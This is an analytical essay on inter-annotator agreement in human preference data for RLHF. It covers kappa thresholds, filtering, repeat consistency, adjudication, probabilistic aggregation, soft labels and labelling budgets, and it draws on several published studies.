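Expertise does not guarantee higher agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists attended a calibration session and then rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that is high when most of the variation in ratings comes from the responses rather than the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Alpha for one factor was −0.203, so the psychiatrists' ratings of the same response differed more than ratings drawn at random would. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

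Jafari and colleagues also write that a review found agreement statistics missing from most of the methodology sections in major RLHF papers. They cite *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), but its discussion of annotator disagreement contains no such count. That discussion gives agreement figures of 63% to 77% from three papers, on OpenAI's summarization data, InstructGPT and HH-RLHF. Casper and colleagues also recommend that companies disclose how they checked consistency between annotators, but this recommendation doesn't show how often papers do so.

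The survey by Klie and colleagues is better evidence, though it covers text datasets in general. It found that about half of the papers with human annotation reported agreement. Some of the others may have had no agreement to report because they used only one annotator. The coding instructions for *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which assesses papers from 2018 to 2025, put such papers in the same "not reported" category as papers that omit the figure. A preference dataset with one label per pair has no agreement to measure unless the team gives some pairs to a second person, as OpenAI did for its summaries.

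### Linguistic tasks and the 0.67 and 0.8 thresholds

Correcting for chance hardly changes the Penn Treebank's figure, since 93% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.92 even if annotators would match by chance on 10% of words. OntoNotes' 90% target is harder to convert because kappa depends on how common each sense of a verb is. For a verb with two senses, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80 if the senses are equally common, but 0.69 if one of them accounts for 80% of the sentences.

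Most of the human preference figures are well below these. The difference probably comes more from the question annotators are asked than from the texts. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers used a shared taxonomy to code the human values in 200 HH-RLHF preferences and reached an alpha of 0.85. They had explored the data together beforehand, so the comparison with HH-RLHF's crowdworkers is uneven. Still, people evidently agree much more easily on what a conversation contains than on which response is better.

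Computational linguists often regard 0.8 as good and 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. These thresholds come from content analysis. In a 1980 textbook, Klaus Krippendorff described a policy of relying on variables with a reliability above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.8. Jean Carletta recommended kappa to computational linguists in 1996, and many adopted the thresholds along with it. On an evenly split binary choice, 0.67 requires 83.5% agreement and 0.8 requires 90%. None of the human preference projects in the table reached the lower threshold.

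The thresholds are conventions, and other fields use different ones. Jafari and colleagues cite 0.40 as the usual minimum for an intraclass correlation. *PrivacyAlign* calls its kappa of 0.606 "substantial", a term from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, whose divisions they admitted were arbitrary. Under Krippendorff's policy, 0.606 would be too low for even a tentative conclusion. A fixed threshold also makes little sense for descriptive projects like PRISM.

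Averages can also hide the cause of a low score. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 research papers. Two of them had a kappa of 0.79 with each other on whether a paper was about alignment, just short of the 0.8 threshold. Each had a kappa below 0.5 with the third, who was applying the label differently. The average of 0.55 could wrongly suggest that all three found the task difficult. Average agreement on this label rose by 0.25 in the next round.

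### When almost every label is the same

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can tell when to use a remembered preference. For example, if a user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn, the assistant should set the preference aside. Two annotators checked 400 situations from 200 pairs. One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable. They gave the same answer for 97.75% of the situations, with a kappa of −0.010.

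Both numbers are correct. One annotator rejected three requests and the other rejected six, but they never rejected the same one, so they agreed on 391 of 400 situations, or 97.75%. Because both accepted nearly everything, chance agreement was slightly higher, at 97.77%. The check succeeded if its aim was to confirm that most requests were fine, since every request was accepted by at least one annotator and nearly all were accepted by both. But there is no evidence that the annotators could reliably identify bad requests.

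This question was a side check. On the main question, whether the preference applied, the annotators agreed 99.25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.985. Both answers were common on the main question, so chance agreement was much lower.

Randomising the order of responses usually protects preference labels from this problem because A and B are then about equally common. Labels for rare faults are more vulnerable. PrivacyAlign's annotators also marked whether each response omitted something it should have included. They agreed 75.8% of the time, almost as often as they did on preferences, but kappa was only 0.120 because they marked just 16.5% of responses as having an omission. PrivacyAlign reports that the majority label matched its gold labels better than this kappa would suggest, so a low kappa on a rare label does not prove that the labels are useless. Teams can avoid much of the confusion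 by publishing a table of how often each combination of labels occurred.

### When a project removes its disputed items

Two annotators label 100 pairs and agree on 73. The team removes 15 of the disputed pairs. Agreement on the remaining 85 is 86%, and kappa has risen from 0.46 to 0.72, above the 0.67 threshold, although nobody has changed a label. The new figures describe the dataset the team will release, but they don't measure how well the annotators understood the task. Anyone who reuses the instructions should expect 73% agreement.

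Filtering like this is common. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three annotators independently label each item for a benchmark of text, image, audio and video responses. They discarded 23% of items because the evaluation criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the preferences conflicted. This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark with clear answers, but agreement on the remaining items would be high because the disputed ones were removed. Removing disputed items is more questionable for training data. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a study of summarization, reports better results from a reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels.

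Ties can have the same effect. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to compare legal answers and kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons, dropping the ties. When the kept pairs were rebuilt from other AI judges' labels, 91.7% had the same preferred answer and 1.2% had the opposite one. These figures cover only the third of comparisons on which the first judge had a clear preference.

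Lu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by reporting agreement before adjudication. But they had revised situations in 107 of the 200 sampled pairs before the annotators saw them, so the agreement figures apply to the revised sample, not to the 1,227 pairs on which they tested models. Although the annotators almost always agreed about when the preference applied, they jointly confirmed the original labels for only 90% of pairs. In 16 revised pairs, they agreed that the labels were the wrong way round.

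### Asking the same person twice

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists and concluded that their clinical philosophies differed. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the user engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. However, each psychiatrist rated each response only once. If they had rated some responses again and given the same scores, we would have stronger evidence that their differences of opinion were stable.

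Most preference datasets cannot show whether annotators would repeat their own judgments because they contain no repeated items. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an exception. People recruited through Prolific compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one response used information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

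| Original preference | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants failed to repeat nearly a third of their choices, even though they were judging answers to their own questions about their own lives. The lower repeat rate for slight preferences supports Anthropic's decision to drop the weakest preferences from HH-RLHF, and the researchers in this study also tested their reward model only on strong preferences. But the sample is too small to establish that people repeat slight preferences less often than strong ones. With 29 slight preferences, the true repeat rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 74%, and the range for strong preferences is about 60% to 84%.

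A model could still predict these people's choices more than 68% of the time. If someone has a usual answer to every pair and gives it 80% of the time, they will give the usual answer on both occasions 64% of the time and the other answer on both occasions 4% of the time, so they will repeat their answer 68% of the time. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 80% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to agreement between people, so 73% agreement does not mean that 27% of the labels are wrong.

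### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels do not record a preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People may answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

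Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

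They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs. This is hard to interpret alongside an overall rate of 20%, and may reflect many annotators having only one or two pairs each. The average difference they give for PRISM, 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, is also surprisingly high, because if four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would need to differ by nearly 60 on average.

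For a stricter test, they narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by likely cause:

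| Likely cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| No real opinion, as with the greeting | 25 |
| Opinion formed on the spot, as with Kanye West | 14 |
| Confusion about the task or careless reading | 4 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 |

The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only identical items that people had rated inconsistently. The researchers acknowledge this, and describe their sorting as interpretation. All the inconsistent greetings and thank-yous ended up in the "no real opinion" group, partly because the researchers had reasoned that nobody could hold a real opinion about a greeting.

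The greeting's scores may have differed for other reasons. PRISM participants rated up to four opening responses together, so a plain greeting may have scored 100 beside worse replies and 10 beside better ones. Replies could also be matched even if the earlier conversations differed, which could matter for a reply such as "You're welcome!" Comparing two fixed responses, as in the three-day repeat, avoids the first problem because the alternative never changes.

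The PluriHarms test has a clearer denominator. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning and had 281 sets of ratings for them. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of the sets and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0. But three pairs are a narrow basis for a general rate, and not everyone would call them all equivalent. In one pair, one prompt asks what degrees Goldman Sachs executives usually hold, and the other asks where its chief executive went to college.

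Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. If this is right, inconsistency is more than random label noise, because discarding inconsistent annotators would make the dataset stricter. However, the rating scale could explain part of this relationship, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a project could not screen it out by recruiting different kinds of people.

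### Monitoring annotators with known answers or repeats

A project can check an individual annotator by inserting items whose answers it already knows, or by showing the annotator some items twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare an expert's labels with repeated items as ways to do this. In their model, an annotator labels a share η of items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The chance of matching the expert on an item is:

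½ + cη/2

The number c measures how strongly the expert and a careful annotator lean toward the same responses. It is near 1 if they would almost always choose the same one and near 0 if most pairs are close calls. For repeated items, the chance that the annotator gives the same answer twice is:

½ + (1 − δ)η/2

Here δ measures how often careful annotators fail to repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues expect it to be small.

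Close calls make it hard to tell careful annotators from less careful ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the expert and a careful annotator each choose the more popular response 70% of the time, so c is 0.16. An annotator who is always careful will match the expert on 58% of items, and one who is careful on only 80% of items will match on 56.4%. Telling them apart would take thousands of checks. If the pairs are clear enough that the expert and the careful annotator each choose the popular response 95% of the time, the match rates become 90.5% and 82.4%. Repeated items separate the two annotators almost as well, at 90% and 82% if δ is 0.2, and can do so even on close calls.

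Liu and colleagues estimated how clear the preferences are in several public datasets. Using a model of annotators rather than a trial with real ones, they calculated that even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 expert-checked labels per annotator for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert who checked several hundred of them might as well do the annotation. They also calculated that having annotators label the same pairs again would usually require fewer checks.

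The advantage of repeats depends on careful people being consistent, and the three-day experiment casts some doubt on that. If the ten participants were always careful, a 68% repeat rate means that δ was 0.64. An annotator who was careful on 80% of items would then repeat 64.4% of their choices, a rate almost as hard to distinguish from 68% as the rates in the example with close calls were from each other. Repeat rates also do not separate careless annotators from careful ones who change their minds. Shortening the gap between repeats would raise the rate, but partly because people would remember their earlier answers.

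Repeated items also miss annotators who follow a lazy rule rather than choosing at random, since someone who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent. Known-answer items can catch this if they include pairs in which the longer response is clearly wrong. They are less useful for matters of taste, where disagreement with the expert may be legitimate. It therefore makes sense to use known answers for clear errors and repeats for close calls. The repeats should swap the order of the responses, so that someone who always chooses the one on the left will contradict themselves every time.

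### Agreement on a shared mistake

A shared bias can raise both agreement and consistency. Suppose the two responses in each pair are equally good. Unbiased annotators would have to guess, so they would agree 50% of the time, with a kappa of 0. If each annotator instead picks the longer response 90% of the time, agreement rises to 82% and kappa to 0.64, and each annotator repeats 82% of their own choices. The labels, however, now mostly record which response was longer.

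Annotators can also agree because they all miss the same error. Casper and colleagues note that annotators' mistakes can be correlated, and cite an experiment in which people checking summaries overlooked more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. If two annotators overlook the same invented fact and choose the more fluent summary, they count as agreeing.

Shared habits may also explain some of the agreement between models. TaP takes the high agreement between models and people as evidence that the models' labels reflect human preferences, but the models agreed with each other even more often than people agreed with one another.

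Franzone and colleagues found a length bias in their legal data that they could not see from agreement between AI judges. The four judges' labels rarely reversed a pair, but the preferred and rejected answers differed systematically in length. More judges of the same kind would not have exposed this, since they would have labelled the same answers by the same rules. A team can detect the pattern without extra annotation by comparing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. To test whether length sways annotators, the team can give them pairs with the same content at different lengths.

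## Resolving or preserving disagreement

When two annotators choose different responses to the same prompt, one may have clicked the wrong button, or the guidelines may not cover the case. The prompt may have two reasonable readings, the responses may be almost equally good, or the annotators may want different things from an assistant. A project that always takes a vote, or always drops the pair, will handle some of these cases badly.

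| Cause | Typical sign | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The annotator changes the label when asked again | Correct the label |
| Unclear guideline | Annotators cite different rules, or none | Revise the rule and relabel the pairs it affects |
| Ambiguous prompt | Annotators describe different requests | Add the missing context, or reward a response that asks for it |
| Near tie | Annotators have slight preferences and often reverse them | Record a tie or a vote share |
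| Difference in values | Annotators hold firm and opposite preferences | Keep both views, or let someone with the standing to decide do so |

### Finding the cause

Some pairs may be hard to judge however the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They trained 33 people from a graduate computer science course for an hour and deliberately left "quality" undefined. The annotators rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. At another time, they chose the better of the two responses, or neither, and marked how much better their choice was. Two people labelled each item in both formats.

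The format made little difference to overall agreement. When annotators compared the responses directly, they gave the same answer 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. Preferences derived from the separate ratings matched 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.38. But annotators disagreed on largely different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the formats' ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They concluded that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

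The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete because nobody repeated the task in the same format. Annotators gave the same answer in both formats only 60% of the time, but people asked an unchanged question three days later also reversed about a third of their choices. With two labels per item, ordinary inconsistency would move many items in and out of the ambiguous set. Chance alone would give an overlap of roughly 0.11 to 0.15, so some items probably were harder in both formats. Still, a project shouldn't call a pair inherently ambiguous just because two people once disagreed about it.

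*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the content of disputed pairs in two datasets. It uses MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 with three to five annotators each. It counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

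The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them then independently coded 50 more from each. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
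| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

One prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a kind of database. One response described the server's virtues in the first person, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input. The user could have wanted either, and a vote between them would mostly show which reading was more common.

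Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes. The table partly supports this, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and almost any two responses differ in length. They also had no repeated labels, so they couldn't tell a lasting taste for short answers from a passing one. Their definition excludes pairs on which every preference was slight, which are the pairs most likely to be near ties. Errors contributed to about a quarter of the disagreements in HelpSteer2, which is enough to justify checking for them before treating disagreement as a matter of opinion.

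### Majority vote

Voting works well if every pair has one correct label, every annotator is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73%, as in InstructGPT, implies that p is about 0.84. A majority of three is right when all three annotators are right or exactly two are:

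p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

With five annotators, the majority would be right 97% of the time.

OpenAI's summarization project allows a rough check of this arithmetic. If its researchers were also right 84% of the time, they should have agreed with a single annotator on 73% of comparisons and with a majority of three on 79%. OpenAI measured 72% and 77%. This close fit doesn't prove that the outvoted annotators were wrong. The predictions would be the same if nobody made mistakes and, for each pair, 84% of people preferred one summary and 16% the other. In that case, a vote would identify the majority preference more reliably than a single annotator would, but it would discard the minority preference.

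The assumption of equal difficulty can also fail. Suppose everyone labels 46% of the pairs correctly, but the rest depend on an error that nobody can see, so annotators guess. Two annotators will agree 73% of the time. A single label will also be right 73% of the time, and so will a majority of three, because more guesses do not reveal the error. Shared bias is worse. If all the annotators favour the longer response, their vote will make the wrong label look well supported when the shorter one is better.

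### Expert adjudication

An adjudicator can overrule any number of annotators. In the tenant's deposit example, a majority vote would favour the response with the wrong deadline, but an adjudicator applying the revised rule would look up the deadline and choose the other response. If the rule didn't cover the pair, the adjudicator would add a ruling to the guidelines that would also help with later pairs.

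Klie and colleagues describe adjudication as slow and expensive, and note that projects can save time by automatically accepting items on which annotators agree. Under the assumptions used for the vote, two annotators would disagree on 27% of pairs. An adjudicator who was always right about those pairs would raise the dataset's accuracy to 97%, leaving only the errors that both annotators made. An adjudicator who was right 84% of the time would raise it to 93%, the same as a third vote. Any gain over a third vote therefore depends on the adjudicator knowing more than the annotators, taking more time, or applying the rules more carefully.

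Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they contain no visible disagreements for an adjudicator to resolve. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) finds doubtful labels another way. It trains ten reward models on the same data in different random orders, then measures how strongly they prefer, on average, the response the annotator chose. A low average suggests that the label is wrong, and a team could have an expert review those pairs first. But all ten models learn from the same labels, so if most annotators favour longer responses, the models may flag a careful annotator's choice of a short one.

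### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Adjudication is harder to justify when experts disagree with each other. Jafari and colleagues reject it for the psychiatrists in their 2026 study, which has enough detail to test their argument.

The researchers wrote mental health prompts with three levels of clinical severity and three levels of directness. The prompts covered dangers such as supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with delusions. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 responses. The three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session that included practice ratings. They then independently rated every response from 1 to 5 on each factor, without knowing which model had written it.

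| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Average: A | Average: B | Average: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
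| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every correlation is far below the usual minimum of 0.40. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56. Disagreement was also large where a bad response could do the most damage. On responses about suicide, ratings were on average 0.598 points from the three psychiatrists' mean, compared with 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The abstract calls suicide and self-harm the worst categories, but disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations, at 0.602.

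The boundaries factor shows how such a disagreement can arise. It measures whether a response makes clear what an AI can't do and when the user needs professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. In the interviews, C said that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

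Jafari and colleagues attribute the experts' disagreement to differences in clinical philosophy rather than confusion about the rubric. Psychiatrist B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." They argue that adjudication would force one expert to abandon a defensible position, and that more discussion beforehand might only have produced conformity.

But the rubric has a gap here. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and, where needed, a recommendation of professional care. A score of 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. No score fits a response that recommends a professional, does not overstep, and never mentions being an AI. If many responses were like this, A and C each had to decide how to score them, and may well have relied on their clinical philosophies. A linguist who saw C's column of 2s would probably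 have rewritten the rubric and tested it again, as the OntoNotes team did with its verbs. The psychiatrists had no second round, so we can't tell from the study whether revising the rubric would have helped.

The harm ratings have a similar problem. In the printed rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores should mean that C found the responses the safest. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret the scores as a sign that C found the responses especially dangerous, and treat this as part of a coherent, strict outlook. Either the researchers reversed the scale in their analysis or C read it backwards, and an adjudicator could quickly find out which.

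An adjudicator could also check factual claims against clinical guidelines and replace the boundaries score with two simpler questions: whether the AI identifies itself as an AI, and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about whether an AI should *always* give the reminder, and clinical expertise cannot settle that for every product. A company could adopt C's rule, and A could then apply it without agreeing with it. The labels would be consistent, but they would reflect the company's policy and would not be evidence that psychiatrists support it.

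Some of the disagreement came from missing information. B pointed out that the same response could suit one patient and harm another, and that each psychiatrist might imagine a different patient. A fuller description of the user would help with this, while a ruling on the existing text would only select one guess about the patient.

Averaging would be a poor solution for boundaries. A 4 from psychiatrist A and a 2 from psychiatrist C average to 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a mildly over-directive response, but neither saw the response that way. The researchers recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start and storing that approach with each rating.

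The low correlations may exaggerate the problem for preference data. The psychiatrists rated responses one at a time, so a difference in strictness counts as disagreement. If psychiatrist A scores two responses 4 and 5, and psychiatrist C scores them 2 and 3, they disagree on both scores but prefer the same response. The study collected no direct comparisons, so it does not show how often this happened. It also included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States.

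### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

Probabilistic aggregation, which gives reliable annotators more influence than a majority vote does, usually relies on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, meaning how often that person reports each label when a given label is true. Nobody has to know the true labels in advance:

1. Start with a guess at each item's label, such as the majority vote.
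2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guesses to estimate that person's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The most accurate votes A, and the other two vote B. A majority vote picks B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing these votes is:

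- if A is correct, 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- if B is correct, 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The votes are four times as likely if A is correct, so A has a probability of 0.8.

This result holds only if the annotator's 90% accuracy applies to the pair in question. If that annotator is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on legal questions, and the pair is about a lease, the probability of A falls to 0.4. Dawid and Skene's basic method estimates one matrix per person for the whole dataset, so it would not account for this difference.

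If a project shows the responses in each preference pair in random order, "A" and "B" only mean first and second, so the matrix can show that an annotator favours the first response but not that they favour the longer one. Recoding the labels as "longer" and "shorter" would let a team look for that habit, but a habit shared by every annotator would still look like the truth.

The main weakness of probabilistic aggregation is that it judges accuracy largely by agreement with other annotators. Given the boundaries scores, it would probably treat Psychiatrist C as unreliable, since A and B are closer to each other. It would do the same to the only annotator who looked up a deadline. It also needs several annotators to label the same items, so it can't be used on a dataset with one label per pair. Klie and colleagues cite several studies in which it produced better gold labels, but they call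 majority voting a strong baseline. Probabilistic aggregation makes most sense when questions have a factual answer and annotators differ in skill.

### Soft labels and the number of votes behind them

A project can also leave the disagreement in the label. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose a response, so three votes out of four become 0.75. If s is that share and d is the difference between the two responses' rewards, the usual training loss is:

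loss = −s × log σ(d) − (1 − s) × log(1 − σ(d))

The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals s, so a vote share of 0.75 pushes the reward gap d toward 1.1. If the project replaces the share with a majority label, s becomes 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it would after a unanimous vote. Training on every annotator's label as a separate example has the same effect as a soft label, except that pairs with more labels get more weight.

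A share based on a few votes is very imprecise. If the population is evenly divided, four annotators will still all agree one time in eight, and half the time they will split three to one. This imprecision makes it hard to study disagreement with most existing datasets.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 labels per item instead. Their INFINITY-CHAT dataset contains about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each of 50 prompts, they collected 25 ratings of each of 15 responses, on a scale of 1 to 5, and 25 judgements of each of 10 pairs, with strong and weak preferences. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 preferences. If a population were evenly divided, 25 votes would split 20 to 5 or wider only about once in 250 pairs.

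Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all annotators give the same label and rises as their labels spread more evenly across the options. Entropy was high for most pairs, and for some, annotators chose all the options about equally often. The prompts were selected for having no single right answer, so high entropy is expected here and shouldn't be assumed to be as common in preference data generally.

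They then compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The scores matched the averages less well on items where people disagreed, and on items whose responses people considered similar in quality. Part of this drop is statistical, because small random differences make up more of the variation among responses of nearly equal quality, which lowers correlations even if the scoring model is no worse. Still, a reward model may be unreliable for choosing between two good poems.

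### Training on the distribution

A soft label of 0.5 can mean that annotators had no preference between two responses, or that some strongly preferred one and others strongly preferred the other. Such strong disagreement occurred in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to separate the two cases. One version predicts a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score, and another predicts how many people would give the response each rating from 1 to 5. They measured how well the models identified strongly disputed pairs with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5.

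| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Training on all the labels made the single-score model less confident. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, it gave the preferred response an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the model trained on majority labels. But its confidence was about the same on disputed pairs, so it did not help to identify them. The models that predicted a spread were better at identifying disputed pairs, with little or no loss of accuracy. Even so, an AUROC of about 0.6 is too low to remove pairs automatically, though it might be enough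 to choose which pairs should get more labels.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models, each with its own consistent preferences. If 70% of annotators prefer response A, reward models holding 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, then adjust the weights. A developer could train a separate language model with each reward model, then show users several answers or let them choose a model.

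On four datasets, a group of two to four reward models was enough to match vote shares better than any single model that always predicts the majority's choice. That benchmark is easy to beat, because such a model in effect predicts a 100% vote share for every pair. A single Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels would be a more demanding comparison, because it can predict a share such as 70%. Compared with that model, the group adds several distinct points of view.

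Those viewpoints may not belong to any actual group of people. Halpern and colleagues use only vote shares, and note that many different populations could produce the same shares. Suppose half the annotators prefer the short answer on one pair and half prefer the blunt answer on another. The shares don't show whether these are the same people. Disaggregated labels with a stable code for each annotator can show this, if the annotators label enough of the same pairs.

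Disaggregated labels also let a team choose how to handle disagreement and change its method later. It can compute a majority, fit Dawid and Skene's model, make soft labels or send disputes to an expert. A team that stored only the majority label no longer has these choices. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref were first released with only combined labels, and HelpSteer2's release also left out the items with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could study the disputes because the datasets' creators still had the individual labels and agreed to share them.

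### More labels per pair or more pairs

Each extra label on a pair could have gone to a new pair, which usually seems the better use when training an ordinary reward model. By a standard result in learning theory, labels with a random error rate e carry roughly (1 − 2e)² as much information as perfect ones. If annotators are right 84% of the time, 30,000 labels on different pairs carry as much information as about 13,800 perfect labels. Labeling 10,000 pairs three times each gives majorities that are right 93% of the time, but these carry only as much information as about 7,400 perfect labels. OpenAI also preferred more comparisons to repeated ones for its summaries.

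Studies of other annotation tasks mostly agree that spreading labels over more items works better than collecting more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel on three datasets of emotion labels. A second extra label on an item improved the predictions about a third as much as the first, or slightly more. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over all the items beat concentrating it on fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

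There is less direct evidence from reward modelling. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) used simulated annotators on HH-RLHF's prompts. One experiment varied label quality with 40,000 labels, and another varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 at a fixed quality. The paper also varied both together. Bradley–Terry models outperformed simple classifiers only when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. However, the simulation set label quality directly instead of adding labels to the same pairs, so it did not directly test the value of a second label per pair.

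*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the strongest evidence that adding more data can do little good. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while a reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size. Each human label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. But curation included checking and filtering pairs as well as labelling them, so these results do not test repeated labelling. They do suggest that the learning-theory estimate holds only while errors are random. If a batch of pairs shares a systematic bias, adding more pairs with that bias will not remove it, and neither will adding annotators with the same habits.

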